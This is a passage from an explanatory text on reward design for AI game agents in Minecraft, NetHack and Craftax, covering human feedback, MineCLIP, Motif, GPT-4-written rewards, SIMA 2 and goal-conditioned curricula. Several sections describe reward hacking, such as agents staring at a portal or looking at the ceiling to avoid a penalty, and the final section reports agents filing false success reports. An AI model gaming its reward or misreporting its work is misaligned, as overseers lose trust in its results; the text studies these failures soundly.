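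People also judged the agents by watching videos of two attempting the same task and choosing the better one. A rating system called TrueSkill turned these choices into a ranking. It estimates each agent's skill and how uncertain that estimate is. After each comparison, it raises the winner's estimate and lowers the loser's, by more if the result was unexpected.

Imitation alone worked badly on some tasks. The organisers trained a simple agent to copy the recorded players, and in MakeWaterfall it didn't make waterfalls. Players spend most of that task walking around the mountains and only a moment placing the water, so an agent that copies them learns mostly to walk.

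The 2021 winner, Team KAIROS, combined human feedback with knowledge engineering, meaning people wrote part of the solution by hand. The runner-up used inverse Q-learning, a form of imitation that estimates the value of each action from the recordings.

In *BEDD*, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues describe the two best entries from the 2022 contest. GoUp's team split every task by hand into the same sequence of stages and used image recognition to spot the target, such as a cave. UniTeam's agent searched the human recordings for the moment most similar to its current view and copied what the player did next. As described, neither method trains a reward model, although the contest was meant to encourage learning from human feedback.

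| Player | TrueSkill score (normalised) |
|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | 2.43 |
| Human expert 1 | 2.17 |
| GoUp | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 |
| Simple imitation | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.35 |

GoUp's TrueSkill score was 1.44 below that of the weaker of the two people, a wider gap than the 1.05 between GoUp and simple imitation. But TrueSkill only ranks players against each other, so an agent can score well without ever finishing a task.

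Milani and colleagues released the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset, which contains 361 hours of human play and 3,049 comparisons between 17 players. The judges explained each choice and answered more specific questions, such as which player found a cave or seemed more human. The agent GoUp made waterfalls almost as often as people did, but it chose poor locations and took poor photographs, faults that a coded test for flowing water would have missed.

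Using a single question as the reward would be risky. Milani and colleagues expect an agent that acts at random to do badly on every question except the one about causing the least harm. An agent rewarded only for causing the least harm could do well by standing still.

The comparisons took 273 hours, or about 5.4 minutes each. At that rate, judging each of the million or so episodes in one of the VPT runs would take around 90,000 hours. The ten hours of feedback that BASALT allowed would cover about 28 comparisons per task, though a judge who just picks a winner would work faster. The time comparisons take may be one reason the leading teams relied so much on recordings and handwritten rules.

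### MineCLIP: matching video to a sentence

MineCLIP replaces the human judge with a network that estimates how well a video matches a sentence. Fan and colleagues collected more than 730,000 narrated Minecraft videos from YouTube. They searched the transcripts for the names of creatures, blocks and items, and cut out 640,000 short clips with the words spoken at the time. One part of the network turns the words into a list of numbers, and another does the same for 16 frames of video. Training makes the two lists similar if the words and video belong together and different otherwise. The method depends on players describing what they are doing, as they often do in tutorials.

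When an agent trains on a task such as shearing a sheep, MineCLIP receives the agent's last 16 frames, the goal sentence, and sentences for other goals such as "milk a cow". It outputs the probability $P_G$ that the frames match the goal sentence rather than one of the others. The reward is

$$r = \max\left(P_G - \frac{1}{N_T},\ 0\right)$$

where $N_T$ is the number of sentences. With ten sentences, a blind guess would give each a probability of 0.1. Frames with a $P_G$ of 0.6 then earn 0.5, and frames with a $P_G$ of 0.05 earn nothing.

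Using $P_G$ itself as the reward, without subtracting the guess, cut success at hunting cows from 83.5% to zero. The subtraction was meant to keep very uncertain estimates out of the reward. It may also help by avoiding survival bias, since $P_G$ is always positive.

For eight tasks that do have a coded test, the researchers compared three rewards. The MineCLIP agents also received a reward for success.

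| Task | MineCLIP and success | Handwritten reward | Success only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 62.8% | 0% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 48.3% | 0.3% |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 52.3% | 0% |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 41.9% | 0.3% |
| Fight a spider | 80.5% | 87.5% | 47.8% |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3% | 49.8% | 8.8% |
| Fight a pigman | 1.6% | 13.6% | 0% |
| Fight an enderman | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
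| Average | 37% | 45% | 7% |

MineCLIP is clearly far better than a reward for success alone. Fan and colleagues also call it competitive with handwritten rewards, because a statistical test found no significant difference. But the test could easily miss a real difference, since there were eight tasks and results varied widely between training runs (by 37 percentage points for milking cows). MineCLIP also did much worse than the handwritten reward with sheep.

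The researchers also trained agents on four creative tasks, with MineCLIP as the only source of reward. Agents dug a hole in 92% of attempts, laid a carpet in 98%, found a Nether portal in 37% and found an ocean in 33%. The researchers also used MineCLIP to judge which attempts succeeded. To check its judgements, people labelled 200 recordings for each task, half of them successes. MineCLIP's F1 score, a measure of agreement that penalises both false alarms and misses, was at least 97 out of 100. This is reassuring for ordinary recordings, but an agent trained on MineCLIP's output searches for whatever scores highly, which could include behaviour unlike anything in those recordings.

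The characteristic error appeared with targets that don't move. An agent rewarded for frames that match "find a nether portal" can see the portal from a distance, stop and stare at it. The frames match the sentence, so it earns reward on every step without coming any closer. The researchers solved this by rewarding the change in the match:

$$r_t = P_{G,t} - P_{G,t-1}$$

Only the overall change in the score counts, as with distance in MineRL's Navigate task, so an agent earns nothing by staring. But this formula worked badly for the animal tasks, and success at hunting cows again fell to zero. Someone therefore has to choose a formula for each task, even though MineCLIP accepts any sentence.

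### Motif: preferences between messages

A language model can also make the choices that train a reward model. *Motif* relies on the idea that judging is often easier than doing. The language model, Llama 2, only has to pick which of two NetHack events is better for the player, without playing the game itself.

NetHack shows a short message on 10% to 20% of screens, for example when a door opens or the player hits a monster. Klissarov and colleagues collected messages from agents at different stages of training and gave them to Llama 2 in pairs. They asked it to summarise what it knew about NetHack, analyse the two messages, and then choose the first, the second or neither. An answer of "neither" trains the reward model to give both messages the same reward.

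The reward model is a small network that reads the message one character at a time. It learns from Llama 2's choices with the logistic formula above, and after that Llama 2 is no longer needed. During play, the agent receives a message's score as reward only if the score is above a threshold. The threshold removes some of the noise from mistaken choices. It also fixes the zero point of the reward scale, since dull messages give no reward.

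Training on this reward led to higher NetHack scores than training on the score itself, and combining the two worked even better. This is partly because Llama 2 ranked messages such as "The door opens." highly, so the agent gets a reward as soon as it opens a door. A novelty reward comes only after the agent has seen what is behind the door, and the agent then has to work out that opening it helped.

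Adding a sentence to Llama 2's instructions could also steer the agents. With a preference for gold, agents collected 106% more of it. A preference for combat led them to kill 150% more monsters, and a preference for going down the dungeon led to 17% more descents.

One weakness is that the reward model receives only the message, so hitting a newt earns the same reward whether the agent is healthy or about to die. For the agents that were supposed to collect gold, one of the three most rewarded messages was "In what direction?", which the game displays when a player starts a command that needs a direction. Nothing has happened yet at that point, and there may be no gold nearby. Shrinking the reward for repeated messages keeps the agent from triggering this one endlessly, but the message is still wrongly rewarded. Sensible preferences also don't protect against faults in another reward, as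 the agent that hallucinated the Oracle showed.

### Auto MC-Reward: a language model that writes the code

MineCLIP and Motif both produce rewards from networks that are hard to inspect. In *Auto MC-Reward*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 write the reward as Python code, which people can read and correct.

GPT-4 acts as designer, critic and analyser. The designer writes a reward function from a description of the task and the game. The function can use the distance to the nearest visible block of each type, changes in the inventory, and the agent's health and past positions, and it can store information for later steps. The critic checks the code for errors up to three times, and an agent then trains on the reward. After training, the analyser reads the last 32 steps of ten failed attempts and suggests to the designer what went wrong.

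Li and colleagues let the designer choose only the signs of two numbers. One is for final outcomes, such as success or death, and the other is for progress along the way:

$$R = \mathrm{sgn}(\text{outcome}) + 0.1\,\mathrm{sgn}(\text{progress})$$

An agent that gets closer to a tree without reaching it therefore earns 0.1, and one that dies while moving away from it earns −1.1. GPT-4 doesn't have to tune the reward amounts, but repeated rewards of 0.1 can add up to more than the reward for success. With the discount factor of 0.99 that the researchers used, earning 0.1 on every step forever is worth $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$, ten times the reward for success. An agent that finds a way to keep earning the progress reward without reaching the tree has little incentive to reach it.

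One agent with an iron pickaxe had to find diamonds underground. The designer first rewarded movement, and the agent walked back and forth. GPT-4 changed the code to reward only reaching places the agent hadn't visited. The agent then kept dying in lava, so GPT-4 added a penalty for having lava in view. To avoid the penalty, the agent looked at the ceiling or the floor, which prevented it from exploring. Finally, GPT-4 restricted how far up or down the agent should look, and it learned to turn left or right and dig around the lava.

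Each agent in the next table started from a network trained by imitation, and its task was to get close to the target.

| Training after imitation | Diamond ore, underground | Tree, on open plains | Cow, on open plains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% | 2.5% | 22.4% |
| Reward for success only | 0.5% | 4.3% | 12.6% |
| Curiosity reward | 39.3% | 45.8% | 13.7% |
| MineCLIP reward | 40.5% | 65.6% | 44.9% |
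| GPT-4's reward code | 45.2% | 73.4% | 56.3% |

MineCLIP helped a lot in the open but barely helped underground, where tunnels look much alike. GPT-4's rewards raised the success rate from 28.8% to 36.5% in the longer task of obtaining a diamond from scratch in a forest.

The revisions were essential, because in the diamond search the designer's code without a critic or analyser led to a success rate of 35.1%, lower than before any reinforcement learning. Adding the critic raised it to 40.5%. The critic can catch mistakes such as code that checks for "magma" when the game calls the block "lava". The penalty would then never apply, and Python wouldn't report an error.

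At 20 steps a second, the analyser's 32 steps cover only 1.6 seconds. That is enough to show an agent falling into lava but not that it had been going in circles for ten minutes, a limitation Li and colleagues acknowledge. They also still had to write the test for success themselves, such as whether the agent is within two blocks of the ore.

### SIMA 2: a model that sets the tasks and marks them

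More recent models can watch a whole attempt and judge it against a written instruction. In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) used this ability to let an agent practise in a game without a human-written reward. The agent is a version of the company's Gemini model, trained further to play 3D games with a keyboard and mouse.

A second Gemini model proposes a task that the agent could probably complete from its current situation. The agent tries it, and a third Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100. The score depends on whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions, and 50 or more counts as success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts. People still influence the scores somewhat, because the researchers adjusted the scoring instructions until the results matched human preferences on a small set of videos.

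The agent was first tested on a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire, in ASKA, a Viking survival game it had not trained on before. Over several rounds, its scores rose above 50 on every task and sometimes exceeded those of human players. Gemini gave these scores, and the agent had also trained on Gemini's scores, so some of the improvement could come from learning which actions Gemini scores highly.

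Gemini is much better at judging these games than at playing them. Without training on game actions, the larger Gemini Pro completed only 7.0% of tasks in SIMA 2's training games. Motif relies on the same gap between judging and playing.

For the main stage of reinforcement learning, before ASKA, the SIMA Team used coded tests instead of Gemini's scores. Each task had a starting point, an instruction and a function that checked the result. Where such a function is available, it takes less compute than a large model and is harder for the agent to exploit.

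### How far to trust an automatic judge

*MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 3,452 tasks with an automatic grader, provides the best measurements of how well such judges agree with people in Minecraft. For each task, the model GPT-4o first writes criteria for six aspects of play, including progress, efficiency and creativity. It then uses every 30th frame of the video to rate each aspect on a five-point scale from very poor to excellent.

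Zheng and colleagues report 91.5% agreement between the grader and human ratings. They asked expert players to compare pairs of recordings, then checked whether the grader gave a higher rating to the one they preferred. The figure is an average F1 score over the six aspects, based on 236 pairs. It excludes pairs that the experts called a tie or equally bad, which are probably the hardest to grade.

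For progress on the task, the aspect closest to a reward for success, the score was 84:

| Judge | Survival | Building | Crafting | Mining | Exploring | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP | 11 | 45 | 44 | 73 | 0 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o without written criteria | 100 | 73 | 53 | 49 | 100 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4o with written criteria | 100 | 85 | 62 | 73 | 100 | 84.0 |

MineCLIP did poorly here, although it had agreed almost perfectly with people on the four tasks that Fan and colleagues chose. GPT-4o did worse on crafting than on other tasks. Crafting often takes only a click or two in a small menu, and if the video runs at 20 frames a second, the grader gets one image every 1.5 seconds and could miss the click.

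Some of the disagreement between the grader and the experts is unavoidable because the experts don't fully agree with each other. When rating single recordings for progress, the grader's ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.83 between one expert and another.

Even a small error rate can ruin a reward signal if success is rare. Suppose a judge recognises 95% of successes and passes 5% of failures. If the agent succeeds in half of its attempts, only 5% of the passes are mistakes. If it succeeds in 1% of its attempts, the judge passes 95 successes and 495 failures out of 10,000 attempts, so 84% of the rewards go to failures. Random mistakes mostly slow learning down, but if the mistakes all come from the same misleading behaviour, the agent learns that behaviour. Proposing tasks that the agent can probably complete, as Gemini does for SIMA 2, reduces the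 problem but keeps the agent away from the hardest goals.

### GROW: capable models with a simple reward

Some recent agents combine a large vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, with a reward as simple as those in MineRL. *GROW* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trains a seven-billion-parameter model to play Minecraft from the screen, with a reward of 1 for completing its task and 0 otherwise. The reward comes from code rather than a model's judgment, and the code checks for a change in the inventory or the death of a particular creature.

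For each task, several copies of the agent play at the same time. If an attempt takes $H$ steps and earns $\mathcal{R}$, the action at step $t$ gets

$$r_t = \gamma^{H-t}\,\mathcal{R}, \qquad A_t = \frac{r_t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $r$ over all the actions in the group of attempts. Training makes actions with a positive $A_t$ more likely and those with a negative $A_t$ less likely. At the discount factor of 0.995 that the researchers used, an action 200 steps before success gets 0.37, while every action in a failed attempt gets 0.

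If every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare, so the agent has to succeed sometimes before reinforcement learning begins. Wu and colleagues met this requirement with three million examples of what players saw and did, many from the VPT recordings.

Reinforcement learning on just eight tasks also improved the agent on hundreds of others:

| Type of task | Trained tasks, before and after | Other tasks, before and after |
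|---|---|---|
| Finding and mining blocks | 35.0% → 90.0% | 41.9% → 59.2% |
| Crafting and smelting | 10.0% → 92.5% | 21.3% → 68.2% |
| Fighting | 45.0% → 85.0% | 19.8% → 47.5% |

A designer doesn't need a reward for every task, because skills such as keeping the crosshair on a block or finding a recipe in a menu carry over to other tasks. But those other tasks are of the same three types as the trained ones, and the code could have checked them too. The results don't show whether the agent would get better at tasks that code can't check, such as building something that looks haunted.

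### AssistanceZero: inferring the goal from a person's actions

All the rewards so far require someone to state the goal, even if only in a sentence. In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues presented AssistanceZero, a method for training an assistant that helps a person build in Minecraft. The assistant isn't told what structure the person has in mind and has to infer it from what the person does.

The method treats building as an assistance game, in which the person and the assistant share the same reward but only the person knows the goal. For example, suppose the assistant thinks that a house and a tower are equally likely. Placing a block for a long wall would earn 1 if the goal is a house and −1 if it is a tower, because someone would have to remove the block. The expected reward is $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, so the assistant may as well wait. The person then puts down a block well away from the first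 few, which people do 80% of the time at this stage when building a house and 20% of the time when building a tower. The probability of a house becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

and the expected reward for the wall block rises to $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. Now it is worth helping. If the person removes the block, that is evidence too, and the assistant can change its plan.

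The game has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, too many to list with a probability for each. AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict the person's next actions and the rewards for placing blocks, then uses these predictions to search through possible plans. It builds on AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The assistant did better than assistants trained by imitation or standard reinforcement learning. In a study with real players, it reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building.

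An assistant trained with AssistanceZero can help build a house that nobody has described to it, whereas the building task in Malmo's tutorial requires a target building chosen in advance. The assistant also has a reason to hold back while it is unsure what to build.

The designers still have to specify a lot. They define a goal as an arrangement of blocks, decide how much each correct or incorrect block is worth, and choose the example buildings from which the assistant learns what people tend to want. They also need a model of how people build, because the assistant can infer a goal from a placed block only if it knows how someone with that goal would act. If the model doesn't allow for experiments, mistakes or changes of plan, the assistant could misread what the player wants. And if the player wants the house to feel haunted, a reward that counts correct blocks captures only the part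 of that feeling that comes from how the blocks are arranged.

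## Training on many goals instead of one reward

If an agent has been trained on a reward for finding diamonds and its designer later wants it to build a wheat farm, someone has to write another reward and train the agent again. Goal-conditioned learning avoids this by making the goal part of the agent's input, alongside the image of the game. The same reward rule then works for every goal, giving 1 when the agent reaches its current goal and 0 on every other step. Someone still has to choose the goals and provide a way to check whether the agent has reached them.

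### The goal as an input

An ordinary policy gives each action a probability that depends on the state, $\pi(a \mid s)$. In a goal-conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, the probability also depends on a goal $g$. The reward for arriving in state $s'$ is

$$r(s', g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s' \text{ satisfies } g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The goal can be a position, an item, an image or a sentence. An agent that reaches a furnace without a stone pickaxe earns 1 if its goal was to stand beside a furnace, and 0 if its goal was to get a stone pickaxe. Different episodes have different goals, and a single network learns them all, so it doesn't have to learn to walk around trees separately for each one.

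Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, use −1 for every step before the goal and 0 on reaching it. If the agent gets there on step $n$, its return is

$$-(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{n-2}) = -\frac{1-\gamma^{n-1}}{1-\gamma}$$

instead of $\gamma^{n-1}$. Both versions favour the shortest route. The −1 version would give a Minecraft agent the incentive to die early described above, but Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a robot arm.

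### Turning a failure into a success

An agent early in training rarely reaches its goal, so nearly all its rewards are zero. Hindsight relabelling lets the agent learn from these failed attempts by treating the outcome it reached as if it had been the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues give the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right but would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

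In a small Minecraft example, an agent starts at (0, 0) with the goal of reaching a tree at (3, 0). It walks one block east and two blocks north before time runs out.

| Step | Action | New position | Reward for the goal (3, 0) | Reward for the goal (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | East | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | North | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | North | (1, 2) | 0 | 1 |

The training program stores the three steps with their original goal, then stores a second copy in which the goal is (1, 2), where the agent ended up. In the copy, the attempt is a success. At a discount factor of 0.9, the return from the first step is $0.9^2 = 0.81$, so the agent learns that going east is a good first step toward (1, 2). It still hasn't learned how to reach the tree. But because the goal is an input, the network can apply some of what it learns to nearby goals, so after many such attempts the agent may learn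 to reach the tree too.

The copy is valid because changing the goal doesn't change how the game responds to an action. However, the learning algorithm must be able to use actions the agent chose for a different goal. PPO normally can't, since it learns from actions that its own recent policy chose for the current goal. *GCHR* (2025) describes choosing the new goal from any state the agent reached from the copied step onwards, not just the final state.

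Andrychowicz and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a row of switches. Each action flips one switch, and the goal is a random pattern. A standard algorithm solved rows of up to 13 switches (8,192 possible patterns). With relabelling, it solved rows of up to 50 (about $10^{15}$ patterns). A novelty bonus wouldn't have helped much, because there are too many patterns to visit. On the robot arm, relabelling also worked better with the plain reward for success than with a shaped reward.

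Relabelling can only teach an agent about goals it has reached, or ones similar enough for the network to generalise. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that the chance of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with its distance. If an agent spends a thousand episodes digging up only dirt, relabelling gives it a thousand examples of how to obtain dirt but none of how to obtain a diamond.

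### Learning from every goal at once

Relabelling an attempt with one new goal still ignores most of what happened in it. An agent heading for a cave may pass a village, and the same steps could also teach it how to reach the village. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the agent on every goal at every step.

They tested this on a version of Craftax with 512 goals, such as having five pieces of wood, standing next to a furnace or reaching a particular dungeon level. They had to define each goal as a condition that code could check, as in a milestone list but with many more entries. Exact game states would have been useless as goals, because Craftax generates a new world for each episode and the agent never sees the same observation twice.

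To avoid copying each step 512 times, the network takes in the state and outputs a value for every combination of goal and action, so one update covers all the goals. This slowed training by only 34% compared with learning about a single goal. The version with 512 copies was 264 times slower than this.

The drawback is that the network has to divide its capacity between 512 goals, even when the agent is pursuing only one. It made progress on hard goals but did worse than simpler methods on some easy ones. Matthews and colleagues fixed this by training an ordinary goal-conditioned network alongside it. On its own, the ordinary network never learned to collect coal when given that goal. The all-goals network learned to do it early, though badly. The ordinary network learned from those occasional successes and became much better at collecting coal than the all-goals network.

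The combination clearly beat the other methods on the full game. On the simpler Craftax-Classic, with 136 goals, PPO did nearly as well while learning only about the goal it was pursuing. The combination apparently helps most when there are many goals and the agent fails at most of them.

### Why the value approximates a probability

With a reward of 1 for success, the value function has a simple meaning. If reaching the goal ends the attempt, the expected return from state $s$ is

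$$V(s,g) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,n-1}\, P(\text{the agent first reaches } g \text{ on step } n)$$

At $\gamma = 1$, this is just the probability that the agent will ever reach the goal. A lower discount factor gives less credit for slow successes. Suppose that an agent reaches a village on step 10 half the time, on step 100 a quarter of the time, and otherwise never. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the value is

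$$0.5 \times 0.99^{9} + 0.25 \times 0.99^{99} \approx 0.55$$

although the agent gets there in 75% of its attempts. The 0.55 is also a probability. If the game had a 1% chance of shutting down after each step, it would be the agent's chance of reaching the village in time.

*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a similar result for an agent that carries on after reaching the goal. The value is then the probability that the agent is in the goal state at a random future moment, with nearer moments more likely to be picked.

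This is useful because some ways of estimating a probability don't need rewards. For example, a network can be trained on pairs of video frames to estimate the probability that the second frame came later in the same recording, rather than being picked at random from all the recordings. Suppose village frames make up 0.1% of all frames but 2% of those that follow a certain view of a path, so they are 20 times as likely as usual after that view. If half the pairs are real, the best estimate for a pair with that view and a village frame is $20/21 \approx 0.95$, from which one can calculate the factor of 20. *PRTS* (2026) gives another reason to learn values this way. The usual method trains each prediction on the next one, so errors can spread between them.

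### Pan-1: later video frames as goals

Pan-1 is a Minecraft model with 4 billion parameters, trained mainly on internet videos. Pantograph, the robotics company that developed it, describes the model in *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (July 2026).

Internet videos don't include rewards or a record of which keys the player pressed. Pantograph handles the missing rewards with hindsight relabelling, which treats a later frame of a training video as the goal of the earlier part. If a player wanders into a village, the recording becomes an example of how to get to that village, whether or not the player meant to go there.

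A model can learn the value, which is roughly the chance that the goal frame will appear later, from the frames alone. It can also learn what the next frame is likely to be if the player is heading for the goal. The chance of success also depends on the player's skill, since a view of a cave is more likely to lead to diamonds in an expert's video than in a beginner's. To account for this, Pantograph has the model judge the player's skill from the video so far.

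After this pretraining, the agent learns to connect its predictions to the controls from a smaller dataset that includes actions. A good value function makes this step much easier, because the agent doesn't have to plan the whole route. For example, if turning left leads to a view from which it has a 30% chance of reaching the village, and turning right leads to one with a 10% chance, it should turn left.

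Alex, one of Pantograph's founders, wrote in an online discussion that the model was trained on about 500,000 hours of video, roughly seven times as much as VPT. Nobody selected the goal frames by hand. Many are uninteresting, but Alex said enough of them are hard for the model to learn from.

Pantograph reports that the model can fight monsters, search for particular objects, cross obstacle courses and build structures. The goals given as images include walking to a village, adding a wooden floor to a house, extending a cobblestone wall, and harvesting and replanting a field. The model didn't train on any of these goals specifically, whereas Dreamer needs a handwritten reward for each new task.

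These examples are better evidence of the model's range than of its reliability. Alex said that the team designed the test environments after training, while looking for interesting things the model could do, which favours tasks it is good at. Alex also said that the model was much less consistent than the scripted characters in ordinary games, though its behaviour could be more varied.

Some goals are also hard to describe with an image. An image includes the item in the player's hand, the weather and the time of day, and the agent has to work out that only the floor matters. An image can't show what is inside a closed chest, or that the player wants the rest of the village left alone. An agent could in principle match a picture of the front of a house by building only the front wall. This problem arises when a user supplies a picture and cares about something outside it. The goal frames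 in training avoid it because each came from a video in which the scene occurred.

### Picking goals by learning progress

In Pan-1's training, the videos determine the goals. An agent that practises in the game needs another way to choose them, and the choice can decide whether it learns at all. *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) reports an early example from Minecraft, where an agent had to find a target in a series of rooms with walls and lava between them. The agent made no progress when it practised only on the hardest version, which had four rooms, and slow progress on an even mix of five versions. It did much better when people arranged the versions from easy to hard, and an automatic method worked about as well as the manual arrangement.

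Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, tried this at OpenAI with a much longer list of goals. Their agent had five minutes to obtain a named item, one of 107, and earned 1 if it succeeded. To choose the next item, they measured how quickly the agent's success rate was changing:

$$\text{learning progress} = \left| p_{\text{fast}} - p_{\text{slow}} \right|$$

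Here $p_{\text{fast}}$ is a running average of recent successes with that item, and $p_{\text{slow}}$ is a running average of $p_{\text{fast}}$, so it takes longer to react. The following numbers are invented:

| Item | $p_{\text{fast}}$ | $p_{\text{slow}}$ | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Torch | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Jungle planks | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
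| Diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent is learning to make stone pickaxes and forgetting how to make torches, so it should practise both. Practising collecting dirt or diamonds wouldn't help now, because it has already mastered the first and can't yet make progress on the second. If only 20% of episodes start in a jungle, even a perfect player can collect jungle planks in at most 20% of episodes. A rule that selects tasks of medium difficulty, based on success rate, might therefore keep giving the agent this task even after the agent has mastered it.

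Kanitscheider and colleagues gave extra weight to items with a low success rate, then spent 90% of the practice on roughly the top fifth of the list. They also added a bonus for collecting any of the 107 items, whatever the current goal. The $N$th copy of an item in an episode earned $0.5^N$, before weighting. The agent got this bonus only if it had never held that many copies before, so it couldn't earn more by dropping an item and picking it up again.

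| Choice of goals | Bonus for other items | Items learned, out of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 17 |
| Random | All items | 43 |
| Random | Only items the agent can't yet get reliably | About 70 |
| Items it is getting better at | Same | 79 |
| Items it is getting better or worse at | Same | 82 |

The bonus had a larger effect than the choice of goals, raising the number of items from 17 to about 70. It worked best when it left out items the agent could already obtain. Otherwise, an agent with a difficult goal could get more reward by ignoring the goal and collecting dirt and saplings.

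Counting losses as well as gains added only three items but made training much more stable. When only gains counted, a small improvement with saplings led the agent to practice more on the surface, where it also got better at finding other items, which led to still more surface practice. Meanwhile it forgot how to mine. It relearned the underground items after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, and later the cycle started again.

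An item counted as learned if the agent obtained it in more than 5% of attempts, which is a low threshold. Each row is a single run, because one run took 21 days on 32 GPUs. The low threshold or variation between runs could account for the difference between 79 and 82 items, but not for the difference between 17 and 82.

### A language model that writes practice worlds

Kanitscheider and colleagues still had to write the list of items. In more recent systems, such as SIMA 2, a language model proposes the tasks. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) extends this approach in Craftax by having a language model write a Python program for each task. The program sets the goal, the surroundings, the agent's starting items and some of the rules.

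Each new practice world is a variation on an earlier one that the agent completes at least half the time. Among the candidates, the method favours those with high learnability, defined as

$$p\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the agent's success rate. This is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.09 at 90%, and zero if the agent always succeeds or always fails. The language model receives a description of the chosen world and the agent's results, describes a suitable next step, and then writes the code. In one case, the agent had learned to make iron armour in a world with extra materials and ready-made workstations. The language model's next version took these aids away.

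The goal is a combination of Craftax achievements, and the agent receives it as an input. The agent also keeps earning the game's ordinary rewards, which caused trouble because it could collect those and ignore the goal. Mitsides and colleagues therefore added a bonus for reaching the goal:

$$B = \max(d,\ 2R)$$

Here $R$ is the agent's latest average return in the real game and $d$ is a minimum. For example, an agent that usually earns 20 gets 40 for reaching the goal. The bonus also makes success rates more informative for the language model, because without it a low rate could mean either that the task was too hard or that the agent wasn't pursuing it.

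After two billion steps, a fifth of them in the unmodified game, the agent's average return in new Craftax worlds was 48.55, compared with 41.59 for the same algorithm without practice worlds. The agent made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best alternative, and defeated a gnome warrior in 15%, which no other method achieved.

Mitsides and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

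| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full system | 48.55 |
| Builds on earlier worlds chosen at random | 46.44 |
| Language model with 30 billion parameters instead of 235 billion | 44.38 |
| Language model chooses goals but can't change the world | 42.82 |
| No practice worlds | 41.59 |
| Language model gets no information about the agent or earlier worlds | 41.12 |

Choosing goals alone improved results by only 1.2 points. Most of the benefit came from changing the starting conditions so that the agent could reach the goal. Like hindsight relabelling, choosing goals well doesn't help an agent that never gets near them.

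These returns are far below the 162 that Cornelisse's PPO agent reached without practice worlds, but that agent trained for ten times as many steps and used a different network. Nobody has tested whether practice worlds would still help after that much training.

Learnability can also give a high score to a practice world where there is nothing to learn. If success depends on a coin toss, the success rate stays at 50% and the world keeps the highest possible learnability score, but its learning progress would be zero. Mitsides and colleagues suggest combining the two measures.

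### One paragraph of instructions: the Ender Dragon

A pretrained model can also pursue a goal given in words without further training. In October 2026, four Gemini 4 Argon agents killed the Ender Dragon without having been trained for the task on a reward from the game. Faldor and colleagues gave them a single paragraph about the game. It set the dragon's defeat as the only criterion for success, allowed any means within the rules of survival mode, and left the agents to divide up the work.

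Each agent controlled its player by writing short JavaScript programs instead of pressing keys. The programs used Mineflayer, an open-source library with commands for actions such as walking, digging and crafting. A program might make the player walk to a certain place and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks. Instead of seeing the screen, the agent then read a text report of its position, health and inventory, or an error message, and wrote the next program. The team ran 2,783 programs in 27 hours and 14 minutes, and 22% of them ended in an error.

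The agents were given the goal in an instruction and worked out how to reach it mostly from the great deal that the model had learned about Minecraft and Mineflayer in training. They lit a portal to the Nether after 1 hour and 42 minutes. To collect pearls from Endermen, which are nearly three blocks tall, they waited in shelters two blocks high, where the Endermen could not fit. To find the stronghold, one agent threw two eyes of ender from different places, recorded the direction each flew, and calculated where the two lines crossed. That point was 43 metres from the portal room.

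Although the agents knew the game, the dragon killed them 69 times. Experienced players know that crystals on top of the surrounding pillars heal the dragon, but it was about 21 hours before one of the agents pointed this out. The agents kept shared notes on what they learned, such as not to wait on the platform where they arrived. They also reused code. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting command, and the fix ended up in 655 programs.

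Some of the team's 605 deaths were deliberate. At one point all four agents jumped into the void so that they would reappear at their beds and the game would reset a stuck dragon. This was a sensible plan because the instruction didn't mention staying alive. Under the penalty of 300 points per death in the survival experiment described earlier, the jump would have reduced the team's score by 1,200 points.

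The agents' own reports would have made a poor reward because some were false. One program reported a success that hadn't happened, and the agent corrected the report two minutes later. Another agent burned to death and, one second later, reported that it was bringing back twelve portions of blaze powder. Faldor and colleagues confirmed the final victory from the server's log, which recorded the achievement for killing the dragon.

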